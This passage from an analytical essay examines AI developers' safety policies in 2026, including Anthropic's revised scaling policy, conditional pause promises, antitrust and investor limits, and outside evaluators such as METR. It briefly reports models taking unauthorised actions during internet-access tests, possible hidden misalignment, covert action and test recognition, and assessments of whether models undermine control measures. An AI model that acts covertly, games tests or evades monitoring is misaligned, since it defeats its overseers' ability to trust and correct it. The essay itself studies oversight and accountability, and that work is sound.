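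Anthropic could carry out every plan in its own column and still be unable to make any of these arguments. It acknowledges this: it expects to lead the industry but makes no guarantee about "the safety level of AI this advanced". A regulator should therefore use the industry column to judge whether a model is safe and the company column to judge whether Anthropic has kept its word.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

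Anthropic has added two kinds of document to the policy. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals with dates. The company does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade itself on them in public. It can change the goals, but promises not to make them easier simply because it has failed to reach them. The roadmap acts as Karnofsky's forcing function, now applied only to work the company thinks it can do.

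The early results are decent. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its moonshot security projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. In February it had set a goal of outperforming its outside jailbreak hunters on chemical and biological weapons by January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" of success. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with that summer's rewards programmes. But Anthropic both set the target and judged the result. Outsiders also learn little from goals a company expects to meet about how it would act if meeting one meant giving up a launch.

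Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the danger from its models as a whole. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models are equally risky. When it argues that the industry's risk is high but that its own models add little, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards and its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in running the company. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, decide.

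A report requires external review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research, and is redacted so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and can publish anything except confidential information, but they normally publish after the decision and can't block it. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In July Anthropic reduced the number of staff who must see the full report from everyone with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 people. The rest get a lightly redacted version.

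Together, these four revisions, made in the four and a half months after the rewrite, gave the trust more power and most employees slightly less.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, in an appendix, but made them depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
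| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall care, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one close competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

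The last row covers the situation that remains when the others do not apply. Anthropic does not list this situation, but it is the one the company expects.

Anthropic promises that when it is in the lead, it will roughly follow Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a leading developer uses its lead for safety. But the promised delay ends if a competitor catches up. If the lead is four months and the safety argument would take a year, Anthropic would pause for at most four months and could then continue without the argument.

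Anthropic's promise for the case where every company is careful depends on the least careful one. Suppose that Anthropic has three close competitors and that each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all three can is then about 34 per cent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they can. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes this objection to an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did. It calls the offer a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would never slow down.

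A conditional promise does have some use. It can keep companies careful once they already are, because none of them has to fear being the only one. It is much worse at getting them to start. If two developers each promise to be careful once the other has shown that it is, and neither has shown it yet, both can keep their promises indefinitely without taking any care. One of them has to go first, or a government has to make them act together. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it says that governance by outside bodies would be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

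### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By the time Anthropic published version 3.0, the other two leading American developers had also made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

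In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless everyone adopts them. It therefore presents them as recommendations for the industry, and says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It sets no conditions like OpenAI's, so it is hard to say what would violate this policy.

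OpenAI's clause is the easiest to enforce because it starts from a fixed requirement, and anyone can ask whether the company met the stated conditions before departing from it. Anthropic's clause starts from the company's own plans and adds to them when rivals are careful or far behind. If a rival is careless, OpenAI may depart from its rule, whereas Anthropic's strictest standards were never binding in that situation. However, Anthropic has to publish what it thinks safety would require and admit where it falls short, while OpenAI has to disclose less about the total risk unless it uses its clause. A regulator could reasonably want both OpenAI's conditions on departing from a rule and Anthropic's published account of where it falls short.

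### What critics say was lost

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had broken its word. Employees joined, and some outsiders defended the company, partly because they understood that it would stop if it could not make its models safe. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in a footnote that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He also concedes that readers could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. I would give the footnote little weight, because Anthropic benefited for two years from a generous reading of its promise and owes something to the people who read it that way.

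A second worry is that other developers can now cite the declaration by Anthropic, a company known for caution, that it will not commit to stopping alone. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses are older than version 3.0, so the rewrite cannot have caused them, but it did remove the contrast between their policies and Anthropic's. Amodei's account of the race to the top suggests why this matters. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and Amodei says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Recruits can no longer cite an apparently unconditional promise to stop as one of those practices.

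Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern when the policy came out. He told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds that force a decision, danger may grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Defenders answer that the thresholds were not working as alarms anyway, because Anthropic could never say confidently that a model had crossed one. That is true, but a rule can force a decision without certainty. Anthropic could have kept the rule that it must stop unless it can show the risk is low, which would resolve every doubtful case in favour of stopping. Anthropic objects to that rule because of the downsides of stopping alone, so uncertainty about the thresholds does not by itself justify the change.

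Accountability has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Outsiders could ask under the old policy whether a model had crossed a line and whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they mostly have to ask whether an argument is strong, which Anthropic's executives judge. However, outsiders have much more to read, and expert reviewers have already publicly disagreed with some of it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had denied.

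Anthropic's new policy also leaves room for disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it had, after reading METR's wider findings and Anthropic's policy.

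Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may well be right, but the same competition that led Anthropic to give up its promise is now weakening what it offered in exchange.

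### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

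This seems to support Karnofsky, whose argument implies that a company will be more honest about a threshold if crossing it brings less of a burden. Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration called for at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had never defined, so admitting to one would have been very burdensome. Under the new policy, the admission mainly commits Anthropic to work it had already begun, and Anthropic made it early, based on a forecast.

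But Anthropic had other reasons to be candid that month. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and companies that mislead investors in a prospectus risk being sued. An earlier draft of the filing had warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold. If crossing a threshold has few consequences for a company, its honesty about crossing it is less useful to everyone else.

It is also unclear what the admission triggers. The promises to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold, but an acceleration happens across a series of models, so no single model crosses it. Even if the definition applied, Anthropic would need clear evidence before it had to delay, either that no competitor was close or that every close competitor was careful. It has told investors only that it is "evaluating the implications".

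Anthropic next repeated the policy's split between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. At the end of November, Amodei proposed that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic would meanwhile wait 14 days as an experiment, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this almost too small to discuss. He would be right if runaway self-improvement took six more generations of models, since six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the wait, because the company exempts safety research and decides what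 counts as safety research.

Still, the 14 days do not depend on what any competitor does, and neither did Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, an earlier model, from February to June 2026. According to Amodei, the delay probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. So a company can drop a promise to stop and still be willing to slow down. But the delays so far have lasted a few months at most, and the developer was ahead of its rivals at the time.

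When Anthropic stopped promising to live up to its ideal, it made that ideal more explicit. The column of industry-wide recommendations provides the target that Simmons wanted and the standard that critics need, while the column of Anthropic's own plans follows Sen in choosing among feasible options. Anthropic doesn't explain how it will get from its own plans to the industry-wide recommendations. It hopes to get there by example and persuasion, which the old policy also relied on and which, by Anthropic's own account, had worked much better on other companies than on governments.

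Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it gave access to. Anthropic never had to act on its old promise, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it or whether doing so would have influenced anyone. No other leading developer made an equally strong promise and kept it, so there is no comparison case. Karnofsky may be right about the pressure on assessors at Anthropic, but the same may not be true at a company with different managers, or at a regulator, which loses no customers by declaring a threshold crossed.

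The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic counts any of its models as highly capable and redacts the report as heavily as it redacted METR's work, it must submit the whole report to outside reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to its competitors, the board and the trust must explicitly approve that reasoning.

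## What limits actors engaged in safety work

Anthropic moved its most demanding standards out of its own plans because it thought it could not meet them alone. Developers, officials, evaluators and safety staff often cite similar limits to explain what they do. Some of these limits would stop anyone, but others last only as long as particular people keep them in place, so it helps to identify those people.

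### "Cannot" and "will not"

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), complained that philosophers had left feasibility in the background for far too long. Roughly, they call an outcome feasible if somebody could actually bring it about. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out altogether. Nobody can finish a two-year study in six months, for example. Soft constraints are economic, institutional or cultural. They make success less likely without ruling it out, and people can often loosen them over time. This leads to two tests:

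1. An actor can feasibly bring about an outcome only if no hard constraint rules it out. The answer is yes or no.
2. One outcome is more feasible than another if the actor would be more likely to bring it about by trying, given the soft constraints. The answer is a matter of degree.

The test of degree does not account for how likely the actor is to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's managers would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping up a six-month pause if they tried, but only a 10 per cent chance of trying. The pause is then quite feasible but has only an 8 per cent chance of happening. The 8 per cent figure is the one an outsider needs when planning for next year, but judging the managers requires the 80 per cent figure.

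Critics object that this test misses obstacles that stop people from trying, such as a belief among junior staff that nobody would listen. An outsider should count such obstacles. But if the only obstacle is that the managers would rather not pause, calling the pause infeasible gives them the excuse that Estlund refused to accept from Bill.

*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* considers feasibility from the viewpoint of the person who has to decide, arguing that the main theories describe people's limits as an observer would. This viewpoint fits the managers, who can't settle whether to pause by predicting that they won't.

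Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, uses two senses of "can" to separate the two viewpoints, much as Timmerman and Cohen used two senses of "ought". The thin sense is for the ultimate standard, and the thicker sense, which allows for people's weaknesses, is for advice about what to do now.

### The kidnapper's argument

In the early 1990s G. A. Cohen made up an example that shows how much can depend on who is speaking. A kidnapper has taken a child, and somebody argues:

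1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

A friend could sensibly say this to the parents, for whom the kidnapper's threat is a fact. If the kidnapper says it, the parents may still do best to pay. But he makes the second premise true himself, and he could make it false right away. If they ask why he won't just give the child back, he has no justification to offer.

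Cohen was writing about well-paid people who say that higher taxes would make them work less, so taxes should stay low for the sake of the poor. An economist can say this to a finance minister, but Cohen thought that when the well-paid say it to the poor, they owe an explanation of why they would work less.

Suppose a developer tells a Senate committee that a year-long pause is infeasible, when the only obstacle is that the company doesn't want one. The committee's adviser has to take this unwillingness as given and recommend something else, such as a law or a series of shorter delays. But the company can't cite its own unwillingness as a justification, any more than the kidnapper can.

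The comparison to a kidnapper is harsh, since he has already done something terrible, and a developer may have a defense that he lacks. Anthropic can argue that it does not control what its rivals would do if it paused alone. The argument that its investors would be furious is weaker, because the company chose to take their money and agreed to the terms.

Even the argument about rivals stops working when the rivals make it to Congress together, because they are then describing their own decisions.

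Inside a company, too, the limits on each actor consist largely of other people's choices. A chief executive may be unable to pause because the board would object, the board because investors would object, and the investors because they expect a rival to take the market. Shlegeris's ten employees are limited almost entirely by other people's choices, while the chief executive has several choices to make.

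### Competition

Developers cite competition more than any other constraint. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in improving its models. METR researchers were studying Anthropic's internal data at the time, and they later estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On benchmarks, it had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The estimate shows how fast a company can be advancing when its chief executive wants the industry to slow down, but it does not show that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because most of that year came before Amodei's essay.

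Still, competition leaves developers some room to make costly choices. When Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic's record, Amodei answered with a list of such choices, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and rivals advertise their own models as more permissive. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries.

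Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated the call to slow down. That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, but contracts signed as ordinary business can still constrain a developer if a dangerous period comes. For example, if Anthropic had to pay the $500 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $50 billion a year whether or not it was training anything. A developer that expects to need a pause could avoid creating this obstacle by paying extra for the right to suspend such a contract.

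In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggested other commitments a company could make regardless of what its rivals did. It could guarantee a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. These would cost little, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Writing in March 2026, they also thought that if Anthropic really believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned harder.

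Careless rivals may even give a careful company more to do. Berg asks a similar question about charity: do people owe the very poor more when others give nothing? One view is that everybody owes only a fair share, but Berg thinks it faces too many counterexamples. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks off, it is not enough to save one of them. Similarly, a careful developer can make up for some of its rivals' neglect by doing and publishing the safety research they don't do. It can't pause on their behalf, because pausing for twice as long doesn't stop them from training models. Only the rivals, or a government with power over them, can remove that limit.

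### Investors and the stock market

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December, according to Fortune. The price would probably fall sharply if the company stopped training for a year. Many employees would lose money, including some of the people whose job is to say when the company should stop.

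US securities law requires a company to tell the truth about anything a reasonable investor would think important, but it does not require the company to grow or race. People who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a misleading statement in the company's registration documents, even if nobody meant to mislead them. A developer that has clearly told investors it may have to pause therefore faces little risk under this law if it does.

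The risk of shareholder lawsuits may discourage listed companies from making firm commitments in their safety policies. If a company promises to stop development at a certain level of danger and then continues, its shareholders may have grounds to sue, but US courts usually dismiss complaints about vague aspirations. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "we aim to" to "we will", and over time policies could lose the firm commitments that outsiders most need.

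But disclosure rules can also serve safety. Anthropic's admission about its threshold for automated research came in a filing to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission already requires listed companies in the United States to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. It could require developers to report on the same schedule when their models escape their control. Investors and the public would then learn of the danger soon after the company did.

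### What directors owe

The law obliges managers to put shareholders first, but less strictly than they sometimes say. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. A board that paused AI development because it feared a catastrophe would be fairly safe legally, since a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too. It would be less safe if it said that shareholders' interests didn't matter. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had defended measures they took against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly by saying that they ran the site for its community.

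Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than this because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so they couldn't cite a duty to shareholders as a reason not to stop a dangerous training run. This was one of the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the company's 2025 restructuring.

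These rules allow directors to be careful but do little to require it. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and shareholders rarely sue directors for favoring profit. A legislature could let a public official sue as well.

Anthropic's other safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect a majority of the board. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not, as thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two parts of the report and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, reviewed another, but both did so at Anthropic's invitation.

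### Agreeing to slow down together

If no developer is willing to pause alone, several could agree to pause together. In the United States, they would risk violating antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations, and an agreement to release fewer or weaker models looks similar.

Antitrust law may prevent AI developers from agreeing to pause, even for safety reasons. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers told its members not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the law assumes competition is good for the public, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that racing is unsafe would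 be making much the same argument. Courts are more lenient when competitors set technical safety standards, and they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A pause might fall anywhere between these cases, and that uncertainty is probably enough for a company's lawyers to advise against it.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from pausing on its own, or from announcing that it will pause if others do, although a court could treat a series of matching announcements as evidence of a secret agreement. It also lets competitors lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Antitrust law therefore gives developers a reason to go to the government rather than do nothing.

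The US government can reduce the antitrust risk for companies that want to cooperate on safety. The Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it would challenge a plan to cooperate. Congress can pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust suits if they keep to it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

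The White House has already brought the main rivals together for a smaller agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it there, agreeing to independent evaluations, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### Pressure from governments

Governments can also penalize companies for caution. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Amodei later wrote that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

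In April, thezvi's *Claude Mythos* described the government trying to disentangle itself from all Anthropic products while Anthropic was trying to help it repair its systems. The timing was awkward for the government because Anthropic had just developed Mythos, which could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system.

The dispute concerned how a customer could use a model, and no official demanded that Anthropic train one. But a government that wants the most capable AI for its army could press just as hard against a pause. Anthropic survived the dispute and had its record listing nine months later. A company that depended on military contracts might well have given in. Only the government can withdraw this kind of pressure, though courts and Congress can limit what a president may threaten.

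Other officials push the opposite way. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. A developer that can expect a lawsuit for carelessness and a boycott for caution will try to avoid whichever would cost it more.

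### What nobody yet knows how to test

Money and goodwill can loosen all these constraints fairly quickly. They work more slowly on the science, because some experiments simply take time.

In a November 2026 post about testing, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that good evaluations are hard to build (reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Small choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice, can change the result. A model may also handle the first message of a conversation well and the fifth badly. Testing can also be dangerous. Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that gave its models internet access after the models took unauthorised actions. The pause was sensible, but it must have left the company knowing less about how its models behave online.

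METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how far this limits what anyone can conclude. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

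If the risk from AI models is low only because the models are weak, it will rise as they become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous aims nobody has noticed, and a 1 per cent chance that such a model could carry them out without being caught. The combined risk is 0.1 per cent. If a later model is just as likely to have such aims but has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the risk is 5 per cent. To keep it at 0.1 per cent, the developer would have to be 99.8 per cent sure that the later model had no such aims, and METR's review suggests that nobody can be nearly that sure.

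Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that its models may be better at acting covertly and recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic still concluded that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely, but METR thought the evidence could not support that much confidence. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. This may well have caught mistakes, but Claude's opinion is weak evidence on whether Claude is trustworthy.

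Developers can't blame all of the uncertainty on immature science. One problem thezvi lists from the same report is that Anthropic once ran AI agents with access to sensitive resources but without monitoring or restrictions. Researchers already know this is a bad idea, and a company can fix it with better management. A developer that pleads scientific uncertainty should say which of its gaps would remain if it did everything researchers already know how to do.

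METR's review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without examining the models or the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic commented.

### Evaluators who need permission

Most outside evaluators can see only what a company shows them. METR was in this position in early 2026, when it studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could release it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, but it does accept access to their models and free use of them.

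An evaluator that offends a company may not be given access again, so even an honest one has some reason to soften its criticism. The field is also small. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR assesses OpenAI. The marriage is not improper, but an industry with more evaluators could avoid such overlaps more easily.

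Evaluators with more access to a company can end up publishing a smaller share of their evidence, because they see more that the company wants to keep from competitors. The October review drew on a single document and was published without redactions. For the November reports on how fast Anthropic was speeding up its own research, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then removed most of their best evidence, though METR could publish a table of the evidence it was and was not able to discuss.

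Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators work inside their companies. At first, both wanted considerable control over what the evaluators published, according to Reuters' reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026.

OpenAI followed a month later with four "embedded assessors". In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company gave each of them a subject:

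- Apollo Research asks whether models try to undermine the measures that control them.
- Transluce checks the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- METR studies alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, helps to watch and debug training. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

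Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms of these pilots, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes more.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire on separate projects |
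| Systems and data | Company laptops, office space and roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | What each agreed question needs, such as unreleased models, code and training data |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
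| Redaction | Only in narrow categories, and METR may dispute a redaction in public | Any confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own conclusions, and OpenAI may ask for a delay |

METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those at OpenAI on almost every point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers said the new arrangement fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also said that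 only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

Conversations with staff matter because insiders know which questions to ask. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantial discussion. This will put some people off, particularly as OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that the lead writer of its safety reports resigned in protest. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, covers this episode. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is itself informative.

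OpenAI may also withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though it has agreed not to withhold data just because they look bad. Apollo set out to answer four narrow questions, so a reader can check whether it answered them. METR's brief at Anthropic is much broader, which makes it harder to notice what METR didn't examine.

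METR is also Anthropic's only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, where SecureBio is now, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Mother Jones thought the arrangement fell far short of the independence of bank examiners, and it was plainly right as far as powers are concerned. A bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to admit one, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR's only power is to publish its findings, which is an advantage over American bank examiners, who must keep theirs confidential.

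Companies could remove many of these limits themselves. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Any developer could do all of this without waiting for its rivals, and none of it would slow training. Anthropic has argued that too few established organisations exist to review its reports more widely. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

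Companies can withdraw these rights, because evaluators' access still depends on company policy while state legislators and Congress work on requirements for independent audits. Legislators could turn METR's proposals into legal rights and have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Developers would then lose some control over their secrets, so they have a strong commercial reason to resist. How hard they lobby against such a law will show whether OpenAI's narrow terms are a first step, as the company describes them, or the most scrutiny it will accept.
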